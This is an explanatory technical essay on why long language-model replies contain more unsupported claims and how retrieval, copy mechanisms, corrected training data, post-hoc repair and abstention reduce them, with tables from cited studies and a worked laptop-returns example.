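Even a developer who rewards supported reasoning may find that long replies go wrong more often than short ones. Long sentences were probably over-represented among the failures in the court and customer-service studies of 2020 and 2021, and later work on larger models describes something similar. But "longer replies fail more often" can mean three different things:

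- A longer reply is more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim.
- Each claim in a longer reply is less reliable.
- Within a single reply, later claims are less reliable than earlier ones.

Long replies may fail more often only because they contain more claims, each equally reliable. In that case, splitting a long reply into two short ones makes no difference to a customer who reads both. Splitting might help if claims become less reliable as a reply goes on.

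### More claims, more chances of an error

Suppose a reply has $n$ claims, and each has the same probability $p$ of being unsupported, whatever happens with the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one unsupported claim}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the probability grows quickly:

| Claims in the reply | Replies with at least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
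| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

The model behind these numbers is no worse at the 100th claim than at the first.

The number of claims in a reply could explain one of the largest length effects in the literature. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked unsupported passages. Of the model's shortest fifth of replies, 27% contained at least one marked passage, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Under the formula, a reply with $k$ times as many claims as the shortest ones has a $1 - 0.73^k$ probability of containing a marked passage, which reaches 85% when $k$ is about 6. A full summary could quite possibly make six times as many claims as a brief answer. But RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, so the long replies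 may also come from different tasks than the short ones. Among replies in the same fifth, length was barely better than chance at predicting which ones had an error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. Suppose a model never errs on half its topics and errs on 4% of its claims about the rest. Its average error rate is still 2%, but only 44% of its 50-claim replies contain an error, rather than the 64% the formula predicts, because all the errors fall in half the replies. For 10-claim replies the difference is tiny (17% against 18%).

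When one error makes the next more likely, bad replies contain more errors, but they don't become more common. The chance that a reply contains at least one error depends on when the first error occurs, and there is no earlier error to make that one more likely. If 2% of claims are wrong on average, but a claim is ten times as likely to be wrong after a wrong claim as after a correct one, about 58% of 50-claim replies contain an error, compared with about 64% if errors are independent.

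### Memory, exposure bias and repetition

Researchers had other explanations for poor long outputs well before the current models, including limited memory. In an LSTM without attention, details of the source and of the reply so far could fade as the reply grew. Attention and the transformer removed this limit for most current assistants, although a model with access to the whole source may still give it little weight.

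Another explanation was exposure bias, which arises because a model learns to continue human text but has to continue its own text when it replies. A mistake may leave it with text unlike anything in its training data, and in the worst case it never recovers. In that case, if each token has a 0.1% chance of being such a mistake, on average about 5% of the tokens in a 100-token reply come after one, compared with 37% in a 1,000-token reply. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) lists two early remedies: scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training text, and training on a score for the whole output.

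This mismatch still exists in pretraining and in fine-tuning on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning reduces it because the model then trains on complete replies that it wrote itself. The remaining harm depends on how well a model recovers from a mistake, which several experiments have tested.

The third explanation was repetition. If a model always picks the most probable token, a phrase can become more probable once it has appeared, and the model may get stuck repeating it. Ari Holtzman and colleagues called this "text degeneration" in 2020. Random sampling breaks the loop, but it can also produce more unsupported content, as it did in the Neural Path Hunter study.

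Models still repeat themselves. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), four models from 2024 wrote long summaries, always taking the most probable token. They often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, especially when the source was long. A repeated sentence can be supported by the source, but a rater would surely mark it down for fluency or relevance. Yang and colleagues removed these summaries before measuring support, so their results leave out this kind of failure.

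### Where errors fall in long summaries

The sources were Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of roughly 30% of the source's length. The long summaries were often much shorter than requested. For 7,000-token articles, the prompt specified 1,400 to 1,750 words, but they averaged between 751 and 925.

One language model split each sentence into claims. A second model compared each claim $a$ with the source piece by piece and gave it the score of the best match:

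$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{m} \text{Entail}(a, d_m)$$

where $d_m$ is one piece of the source. Each summary was then cut into five equal parts. The table gives the scores for the long summaries on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the eight source lengths.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
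| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.5 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 82.1 |

(The main text of the paper prints GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name. These averages use the appendix, where Llama's figures agree with a second table.)

GPT-4o mini's score falls steadily, as one would expect if errors built up. Llama's score hardly changes over the first four fifths and then drops by about 8 points, which looks more like a problem with endings. Part of that drop could come from the measurement, because the checker compares each claim with only one piece of the article at a time. Summaries often end with a general remark on why the subject matters, which the article as a whole might support even if no single piece does.

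To find out whether all summaries end weakly, Yang and colleagues scored human summaries of news articles in the same way. The human scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while Llama's fell below 60. This is good evidence that the decline isn't inherent to summarizing. But the human summaries in that collection are lists of highlights with no concluding paragraph, so the comparison doesn't show how well people's concluding paragraphs would score.

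Yang and colleagues also write that the late decline becomes more severe in long summaries. The results are more mixed when we average their figures for both lengths and measure the decline as the mean of the first four fifths minus the last fifth.

| Model | Average score, short | Average score, long | Drop at the end, short | Drop at the end, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 69 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
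| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 76 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 72 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 83 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Asking for longer summaries clearly lowered the average score for GPT-4o mini and Llama, made little difference for Qwen and raised it for Mistral. The drop at the end grew for two models and shrank for the other two. Mistral is an exception to the pattern of lower scores at the end only in its long summaries, since its short ones scored lowest in the last fifth at seven of the eight source lengths. The evidence that later parts are worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that length makes the decline steeper.

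Yang and colleagues suspected that a model shifts its attention from the source to its own words as it writes. In Llama, the average attention weights they measured for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, the weights for all three were similar. This fits the difference in the two models' scores, but it compares only two models, and nobody altered the attention to see whether the errors changed. The last sentence also has more earlier output to attend to, whether or not that output is accurate.

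Finally, they tried four remedies with Llama on 7,000-token articles.

| Method | Mean of the first four fifths | Last fifth | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 74.3 | 64 | 10.3 |
| Summarise the article in chunks, then merge (BooookScore) | 77.0 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Attend to only part of the input (MInference) | 76.0 | 69 | 7.0 |
| Use a version trained on long outputs (LongWriter) | 76.5 | 70 | 6.5 |
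| Favour tokens that fit the source (AdaCAD) | 79.8 | 64 | 15.8 |

Summarising in chunks worked best at the end, perhaps because the model never had to produce a long summary directly from a long source. AdaCAD had the largest drop because it didn't improve the ending, but it matched or beat Llama alone in every fifth, so a large drop doesn't always mean a worse summary.

### Running out of reliable facts

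The summaries don't explain why a model's claims should become less reliable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three possible reasons in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. The model wrote from memory, and the checker looked for evidence on Wikipedia and Google, so the scores measure whether claims are true rather than whether a supplied source supports them.

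In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims passed, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. A 500-word biography has roughly five times as many claims, and each is 1.7 times as likely to be false, so it contains nearly nine times as many false claims. If the error rate had stayed the same, it would contain only five times as many. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share of true claims fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

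The checker agreed with people on 89% of claims in a separate test, so the exact levels are uncertain. Longer biographies also include more obscure details, which are harder to find online even when true, so some of the decline might come from failed searches.

A model might lose accuracy in longer replies simply because more text precedes each new sentence. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then write 200 words on the person's career, and they scored only the career section. When the early-life section grew from about 100 to 400 words, accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, accuracy rose slightly. At these lengths, earlier text alone did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

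Another possibility was that the model runs out of the facts it knows best and has to use less certain ones. The test compared 400-word replies on a single topic with 400-word replies that gave 200 words to each of two topics. The two-topic replies were more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For example, accuracy for early life and personal life was 85.4% with two topics and 82.5% with one. Since the total length was the same, the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic.

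One example is a biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version gives February 2010 as the date he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, while the 200-word version wrongly gives 2009.

A source can run out in the same way. The shop's record for the Tarn 14 laptop has two entries, colours and returns. If a customer asks for a 300-word description, the model will use both in a sentence or two, and after that it can only repeat itself, write generalities or invent details.

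Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found something similar with pictures in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. (An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which can take images as input.) They had three models describe 500 photographs and recorded where in each description the model mentioned an object that wasn't there. Most of these mentions came late. When the researchers cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, which left fewer real objects to describe, the models invented objects earlier. They also did so earlier when the prompt already described part of the picture and asked for other details, and earlier still when the prompt contained more sentences of description.

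Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is the demand for further content that stays coherent and complete, rather than length itself. The cropping test supports this well because it changes the picture but not the amount of text. The test with extra description is weaker evidence because the added sentences also lengthen the text before the reply. A shift to earlier positions also doesn't necessarily mean that the models invented more objects in total.

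### Errors that lead to further errors

The last possible explanation is that one mistake causes others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models evidently had the knowledge to reject most of the claims, but generated them to support an answer they had already given.

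A shop's assistant might begin with "Yes, you can still return it" on day 20 and then have to explain why, perhaps by stating a 30-day return period that contradicts the record. A reasoning model that checks the record before answering should be less prone to this error, at least if its reasoning is sound.

An early error does not always lead to more errors later in a reply. Zhao and colleagues changed the opening sentence of GPT-4o's biographies to make it false, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point. Accuracy over all the later sentences was 91.2% after a false opening and 90.8% after the original. A wrong birth date does little to force errors in the sentences that follow, so this test may not show what happens after a wrong answer to a direct question.

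They also measured whether false claims tend to occur next to each other. The correlation between errors in adjacent claims was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims farther apart, so they call the effect weak. Chakrabarti measured a similar effect in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and treats it as a serious problem. An unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size.

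The two results are closer than they sound. If a share $p$ of all claims is false and the correlation between neighbours is $r$, then

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous false}) = p + r(1 - p), \qquad P(\text{false} \mid \text{previous true}) = p(1 - r)$$

If $p$ is 9.5%, as in GPT-4o's 500-word biographies, and $r$ is 0.1, the chance that a claim is false is 18.6% after a false claim and 8.6% after a true one. This "weak" correlation therefore gives a ratio of about 2.2, which is above Chakrabarti's whole range.

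Neither figure proves that the earlier error caused the later one. If a model invents an award and gives it a year and a category, the checker finds several false claims in a row that come from one mistake. Chakrabarti tried to isolate the cause by having a larger model score each possible next token. Where the two models disagreed sharply, the software made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the disagreement was unusual. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply by 35% to 74%. The method holds the average disagreement fixed to avoid changing the smaller model's knowledge. But the larger model still helped decide which tokens to discourage, so some of its knowledge may have influenced the replies.

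Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one set of open-ended prompts, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from about 63% at the start of a reply to roughly 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rate rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The large model deteriorated more but had a far lower rate throughout. The experiments covered only text written from memory, without source documents or dialogue.

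Experiments with long series of simple steps give clearer evidence that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. In the main task of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model repeatedly looks up numbers and adds them to a running total. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy at each step declined over time, and errors in the history caused more errors regardless of the model's size. This effect, called self-conditioning, disappeared when the models reasoned before each answer.

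Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a great deal because it left fewer of the model's own mistakes in its context, but this works only if the model no longer needs anything in the older turns. Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. The decline also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models kept a written counter that went up by one at each step, and it stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

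### Early assumptions in long conversations

Mistakes can also carry over from one reply to the next. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares giving a model complete instructions at once with having a simulated user reveal the same instructions bit by bit. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on it too much. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot.

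These scores measure task success, not unsupported content, but a guess about what the user wants becomes an unsupported claim if the model later treats it as fact. Suppose a customer writes "I'd like to return my laptop", and the assistant assumes the laptop is a Tarn 14 delivered last week. Every later message about deadlines and refunds may depend on that assumption. In the citation benchmark of February 2026, failure rates in law, research and medicine also rose from one reply to the next.

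*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It argues that the simulated users were unusually passive and never corrected a wrong assumption, so the models failed because they didn't know what the user intended, not because they couldn't do the task. When a second component rewrote the user's messages to make the intention explicit, performance recovered substantially. If this is right, the length of the conversation matters less than how the information arrives. Real customers will correct some wrong guesses, such as the wrong laptop, but they can't correct a wrong return period if they don't know the right one.

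### Longer replies with fewer errors

Asking for longer replies reduced errors in one experiment from *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026), the opposite of what we would expect if length itself caused them. Fujikawa and Sato needed long answers to test a hallucination detector, so they added an instruction to write either about 180 words on three numbered aspects of the subject or about 750 words on ten. The table gives the share of replies that a model judge labelled as hallucinated.

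| Model | Original prompt | 180 words, 3 aspects | 750 words, 10 aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction training | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The instruction also imposed a structure, so the fall from 83.6% to 12.3% shows the effect of the whole prompt rather than of length alone. The step from 180 to 750 words is better evidence about length. Mistral's average reply grew fourfold, from 239 to 956 tokens. If its claims had stayed equally reliable and errors were independent, the share of replies with an error would have risen from 12.3% to about 41%, but it fell to 7.0%.

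This result has at least two possible explanations. Ten aspects may give the model more topics on which to use the facts it knows best, which fits the two-topic result of Zhao and colleagues. The judge may also have missed more errors in the longer replies. GPT-5 mini labelled each reply as a whole, from its own knowledge and without searching, and a single false date is easier to overlook in 750 words than in 180. Fujikawa and Sato warn against comparing these settings as a test of length. Checking each claim separately would show which explanation is right.

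The opposite mistake is to blame length for failures that the question caused. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three kinds of questions about 856 chest X-rays. They counted failing to mention a real finding as a type of hallucination. Outputs with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, and those without one averaged 402. Length alone predicted hallucination fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78 (0.5 is chance).

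GPT-5.1's results show how much of this depends on the question:

| Question | Average length in characters | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Is a particular finding present? | 339 | 29.8% |
| Describe all the findings | 2,084 | 86.9% |
| What diagnoses are possible? | 2,752 | 96.5% |

Listing possible diagnoses takes more words than answering yes or no, but it also invites speculation. When Wang and Li analyzed each kind of question separately, length still predicted errors for possible diagnoses (0.79) and, less well, for full descriptions (0.65), but it did slightly worse than chance for questions about a particular finding (0.45). A hospital that cut its lists of possible diagnoses to 339 characters would have no reason to expect an error rate of 29.8%.

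## What copying, retrieval, cleaner data and correction achieve

Cutting a reply short prevents some unsupported claims, but it also leaves out information the customer may need. Developers have therefore tried giving the model better source material, training it on better examples, correcting its replies and letting it answer "I don't know". These methods address different causes of unsupported content, and none eliminates all errors.

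### Copying from two places

A model that can only choose words from its vocabulary has trouble with rare names and can't write words outside it. A copy mechanism lets the model take such words from its source. The Cross Copy Network, a 2020 model by Ji and colleagues for court and customer-service dialogue, can copy from the current conversation and from similar past cases.

At each step, let $V(w)$ be the vocabulary's probability for the word $w$. The network also spreads attention over the words of the conversation and over those of the similar cases. Let $C(w)$ and $S(w)$ be the total attention on $w$ in each. Then

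$$P_1(w) = \alpha V(w) + (1 - \alpha) C(w)$$

$$P_2(w) = (1 - \beta) P_1(w) + \beta S(w)$$

The network recomputes the gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, at every step. It copies less from the conversation when $\alpha$ is high and more from similar cases when $\beta$ is high. $P_2$ is the final probability.

Suppose an agent has already told a customer that the Tarn 14 laptop has a 14-day return period. The similar case concerns a tablet with a 30-day return period. The model has generated "You can return it within", and the gates are $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$. All the numbers are invented.

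| Next word | $V$ | $C$ | $P_1$ | $S$ | $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "30" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

The right answer is about four times as likely as the wrong one after the first gate, but the second gate makes the wrong answer nearly twice as likely as the right one. "14" would remain the more likely answer only if $\beta$ were below about 0.32.

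Neither equation tests whether a copied fact applies to this customer. The network could learn to lower $\beta$ before a fact that differs between cases, but it would rarely learn to do so for numbers from the JD.com data, because the corpus makers replaced numbers with a placeholder. Ji and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for a word that occurs in a similar case but not in the vocabulary. This makes rare words, including another customer's product name, easier to copy.

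In the 2021 study's invoice example, the Cross Copy Network left the tax number out of its reply. The customer in the similar case had already offered a tax number, so the agent needed to ask only for the header. That answer was incomplete for the current customer. As printed, the current conversation contains the full answer in an earlier message.

The best test of the second gate is a comparison with a version of the same network that copies only from the conversation. Ji and colleagues report these scores:

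| Similar cases used | Court BLEU | Court relevance | Service BLEU | Service relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.65 | 1.04 | 15.75 | 0.95 |
| One | 23.11 | 1.03 | 16.90 | 0.97 |
| Two | 23.24 | 1.10 | 18.52 | 1.01 |
| Three | 24.75 | 1.12 | 19.53 | 0.98 |

Giving the model one similar case raised the BLEU score on the court data by 3.5 points, but raters found the replies no more relevant. With three cases, the relevance rating rose by 0.08, which could be chance with 300 rated replies. The similar cases evidently helped the model sound like a judge or an agent. This may be enough for routine questions that judges can ask in many cases, such as whether a borrower has paid interest.

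Copying helps a model produce rare words, but it can't supply information missing from the text it copies from, and the model can misuse what it copies. The 2021 study also criticises the earlier network for copying from the wrong position and missing keywords in distant sentences.

### Ignoring a past reply or copying too much of it

Other dialogue models receive a whole past reply as an example. *Retrieve and Refine* (2018) describes a system that finds a past reply and has a second model rewrite it. One variant returns the original reply if the rewritten one overlaps with it by more than 60%.

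Dialogue models that are given a retrieved reply as an example tend either to ignore it or to copy too much of it. *Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces both faults to training. In one conversation from the paper, someone asks what kind of animals the other person looks after. The human answer is that they work with a variety of animals, but the retrieved reply is "I raise two dogs." Both answers make sense, but the second is little help in predicting the first. After training on many such pairs, the model learns to ignore retrieved replies.

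Some later developers trained their models with the human reply itself, or a slightly altered version, as the example. Copying then nearly always worked, so the models learned to copy too much. Given a past remark about how hard it is to get things done around coworkers, one model produced "anything done with coworkers gets to get done with anything".

Han and colleagues choose training examples that are close to the human reply in meaning but not in wording. They also give less weight to examples that don't fit the conversation. Raters found the resulting replies more appropriate and informative. But they didn't check whether the replies' claims were supported, and a reply such as "I raise two dogs" can fit the conversation even though the chatbot made it up.

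Retrieved examples can also prevent errors. In *Retrieval-based Goal-Oriented Dialogue Generation* (2019), the baseline models tended to put details from the wrong domain into a reply, as when a reply about a hotel booking includes a restaurant's details. The model with retrieved examples usually stayed within the right domain.

### Looking up documents

A past conversation is a poor source of facts about a new customer, so most later systems retrieve documents instead. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested retrieval on chats about topics absent from the training data. Their systems searched all of Wikipedia. Researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies from each system and could compare each one with the human reply and the passage that reply was based on. The table gives the percentage of replies with each property.

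| System | Passages retrieved | Some false or mixed-up content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, without retrieval | 0 | 68.2 | 34.1 | 85.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6 | 94.9 | 71.2 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0 | 93.2 | 77.4 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9 | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

Retrieval cut the rate of false content by more than two thirds in every version. In a chat about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, the models correctly said he was born in 1977. One also called him the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but later stopped being true. The rating measured whether content was false, so it did not penalize true statements that the passages did not support.

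Giving FiD-RAG 25 passages instead of 5 raised the rate from 7.9% to 19.8%, a difference hard to attribute to chance. Shuster and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they combine documents. The rates for RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence fit that explanation, since RAG-Token can favour a different passage for each word, while RAG-Sequence uses one passage for a whole candidate reply. FiD-RAG fits it less well, because it also combines passages but had the lowest rate when given five.

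Retrieval addresses missing knowledge, so the model no longer has to guess a birth year that it saw at most once in training. But the search may fail, or the model may not follow the retrieved text.

### Finding the right passage and following it

These two failures need different repairs, so it helps to measure them separately. Let $f$ be the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage. Let $u_1$ be the rate of unsupported replies when it does, and $u_0$ the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

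$$u = f u_1 + (1 - f) u_0$$

Suppose a shop's search succeeds 80% of the time, and 10% of replies are unsupported when it succeeds ($u_1$) and 60% when it fails ($u_0$). Then 20% of all replies are unsupported. A perfect search would reduce this to 10%. If the search stayed the same but the model always followed the right passage when it was found, 12% of replies would still be unsupported.

Shuster and colleagues come close to such a comparison by giving BART the passage that the human had used. They measured word overlap between the reply and that passage on a scale from 0 to 100. BART's replies scored 17.7 without documents, 26.0 with retrieved ones and 61.2 with the human's passage. This suggests that the search was a large part of the problem, although a reply based on a different but equally good passage would score low. Human replies scored 35.9, so BART also repeated much more of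 the passage than people do when it was given the same one.

More recent tests still found unsupported content when users supplied the documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers from three commercial tools working with the same document collection and found unsupported content in 12: 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. The paper attributes NotebookLM's lower rate to the way it retrieves and cites text. That may be right, but a gap as large as the one between NotebookLM and ChatGPT would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap is also smaller if we count errors instead of answers. NotebookLM's faulty answers averaged three errors each and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5, for totals of about 6 and 9.

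*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) puts whole collections of documents into the model's input. For questions that one document answers, Mistral-Large-3 scored 90.2% with 32,000 tokens of input, 89.4% with 128,000 and 80.5% with 200,000. The right document was always in the input, so no search software could have missed it. But the model still had to find it among the others, so these errors don't come from misreading alone.

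*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that plan their own searches, lists several ways unsupported content persists despite retrieval. A passage can be on the right topic but lack the answer, retrieved documents can conflict, and a model can overlook text in the middle of a long input. Better search helps find passages that contain the answer, but resolving conflicts requires a rule about which document to trust, and a longer list of results may cause the model to overlook more text. When a system searches repeatedly, it can also base its next search on an unsupported claim it generated earlier.

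For GPT-5.2 with web search, following the source was the harder part in the citation benchmark of February 2026.

### Training on corrected conversations

Models depart from a passage partly because people did so in the training data. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had ten trained workers correct 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers labelled each reply, then replaced whatever the passage didn't support with supported content in their own words. If the passage didn't answer a question, they had the speaker say they didn't know and offer something relevant from the passage instead.

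In one conversation, a user who was afraid of sharks asked whether the other speaker surfed. The workers replaced the original reply, "I absolutely love to surf", with one saying that a bot can't surf and giving a fact about surfing from the passage. The user's next question, about where the speaker liked to surf, no longer made sense, so they changed that too. In all, they edited 84.7% of the replies based on passages and 28.1% of the users' messages.

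Of 500 corrected replies checked, 94.4% were supported. Dziri and colleagues then trained several models on the original and corrected conversations and gave them the right passage in every test. Human raters judged 200 replies from each version of T5. An automatic critic, which the team had trained on its own labels, judged replies to the test set. The last three columns show human ratings from 1 to 4.

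| Training of T5 | Unsupported, raters | Unsupported, critic | Cooperative | In its own words | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 55.8% | 46.5% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Corrected conversations | 23.2% | 4.3% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Corrected, with a contrastive loss | 19.9% | 1.4% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

Training on cleaner data more than halved the rate of unsupported replies, although the corrected collection was only about a third the size of the original. The other qualities also improved, but raters scored them only for replies they had judged to be supported, so the averages leave out more than half of the replies from the model trained on the original data.

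The critic greatly underestimated the remaining problem. Even if all its flags were right, the percentages imply that it caught at most about 83% of the first model's bad replies and 19% of the second's. A developer who relied on the critic would think the problem nearly solved, although human raters still found unsupported content in more than one reply in five.

The contrastive loss in the last row adds a term that ordinary training lacks. Let $c$ be a vector for the conversation and passage, $x^+$ one for a supported reply, and $x'$ stand in turn for that reply and for up to eight unsupported ones. The extra loss is

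$$-\log \frac{e^{c \cdot x^+}}{\sum_{x'} e^{c \cdot x'}}$$

The contrastive loss is small when the supported reply matches the conversation and passage much better than the unsupported replies do. Dziri and colleagues produced most of the unsupported replies by changing verbs or names in the passage and having a model reply to the altered version. The further drop from 23.2% to 19.9% is small for samples of 200.

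The benefits of training on FaithDial also partly carried over to other collections. On TopicalChat, 71.4% of T5's replies were unsupported when it was trained on TopicalChat itself, and 41.0% when it was trained on FaithDial. On CMU-DoG, the same change lowered the rate from 68.4% to 48.4%. Raters found the supported replies slightly less cooperative on both collections.

Corrected data addresses a model's tendency to imitate people who add unsupported content. Imitation doesn't explain the errors that remain, since only 5.6% of the corrected human replies were unsupported, about a quarter of T5's rate. T5 probably still drew on associations from pretraining. If the shop's search returns the wrong passage, FaithDial can help only by teaching the model to reply that the answer isn't there.

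### Correcting a finished reply

A separate program can also check a reply and repair it, without retraining the model that wrote it. Dziri and colleagues do this in Neural Path Hunter, for chats based on a knowledge graph. The program works in four steps:

1. A detector marks names in the reply that the facts don't seem to support.
2. The program blanks them out.
3. A language model uses the conversation and the rest of the reply to compute what kind of name belongs in each gap.
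4. The program compares the result with names in the nearby part of the graph and inserts the best match.

In one conversation about Roald Dahl, the model generated a reply saying that he had also written *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. The program replaced these titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

The team put errors into human replies to train the detector. They replaced names with others of the same type, or swapped the two names in a fact so that, for example, a book was given as the author of its writer.

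For each of three dialogue systems, human raters then judged 200 replies that the detector had flagged. The figures are percentages of those replies.

| System | Unsupported, before | Unsupported, after | Fluent, before | Fluent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.5 | 56.5 | 92.5 | 88.5 |
| AdapterBot | 95.5 | 59.0 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT2-KE | 97.0 | 58.5 | 91.5 | 86.0 |

The program repaired about four in ten of the bad replies it tried to fix, with a small loss of fluency. It must repair a smaller share of all bad replies, because the detector misses some. If the detector catches 61% of bad replies, the share of hallucinated text it found in its own test, the program repairs about a quarter of all bad replies.

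Choosing the replacement is also hard. When the team blanked out names in human replies, the program's first choice was right 73% of the time. When it replaced every name in GPT-2's replies, even the supported ones, the automatic support score fell from 26.5 to 18.2, well below the score without any correction. A repair program therefore needs a detector to keep it from changing supported text.

Neural Path Hunter is designed to correct wrong names, whatever caused them. It would not change an invented refund time or a promise if the sentence contained no suspicious name. It also needs a graph that contains the right answer.

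RHO intervenes earlier. Ji and colleagues match names and relations in the conversation to entries in the graph. They add two vectors to the model's usual vector for each matched word:

$$\tilde{w} = w + w_{\text{local}} + w_{\text{global}}$$

The local vector represents the matching entry alone. To build the global vector, the model weights all the relevant facts by how well they fit the word. For example, if a conversation mentions *X-Men 2*, the fact about its director can influence how the model represents the title before it writes anything.

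In RHO, the dialogue model writes several candidate replies, and a second model then tries to trace a path through the graph for each one. RHO picks the candidate that makes the supplied facts the most probable path. This assumes that the facts behind a supported reply should be recoverable from the reply itself.

Raters judged 72.7% of replies supported for GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, 75.0% for BART with Neural Path Hunter, and 81.7% for RHO. Nearly all of RHO's advantage came from the added vectors, since re-ranking contributed only one point. Re-ranking can only choose among replies the model has generated, so it can't help if all of them contain the same unsupported claim.

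RHO makes the supplied facts easier for the model to use but doesn't change the training conversations, which often mention things the facts don't support. Of RHO's replies, 10.0% added something unverifiable without contradicting the source, and 7.7% contradicted the source without adding anything unverifiable. Other replies left out part of the answer or fitted the conversation badly.

Developers can now have a language model revise its own draft. In Anaokar and colleagues' work on chatbots for Indian consumer law, the version that revised its draft received fewer flags than the version that checked each claim, and it used three model calls per reply instead of four. Many of the flags were false, so it is unclear which method removed more real errors. With either method, the model that checks the reply can miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

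### Declining to answer and asking the user

Training can teach an assistant to say when the source doesn't contain the answer. On 200 questions that the passage couldn't answer, raters judged 83.2% of replies appropriate when T5 was trained on FaithDial with the contrastive loss, and 33.3% when it was trained on the original conversations. The training methods also differed, so cleaner data may not account for the whole gap.

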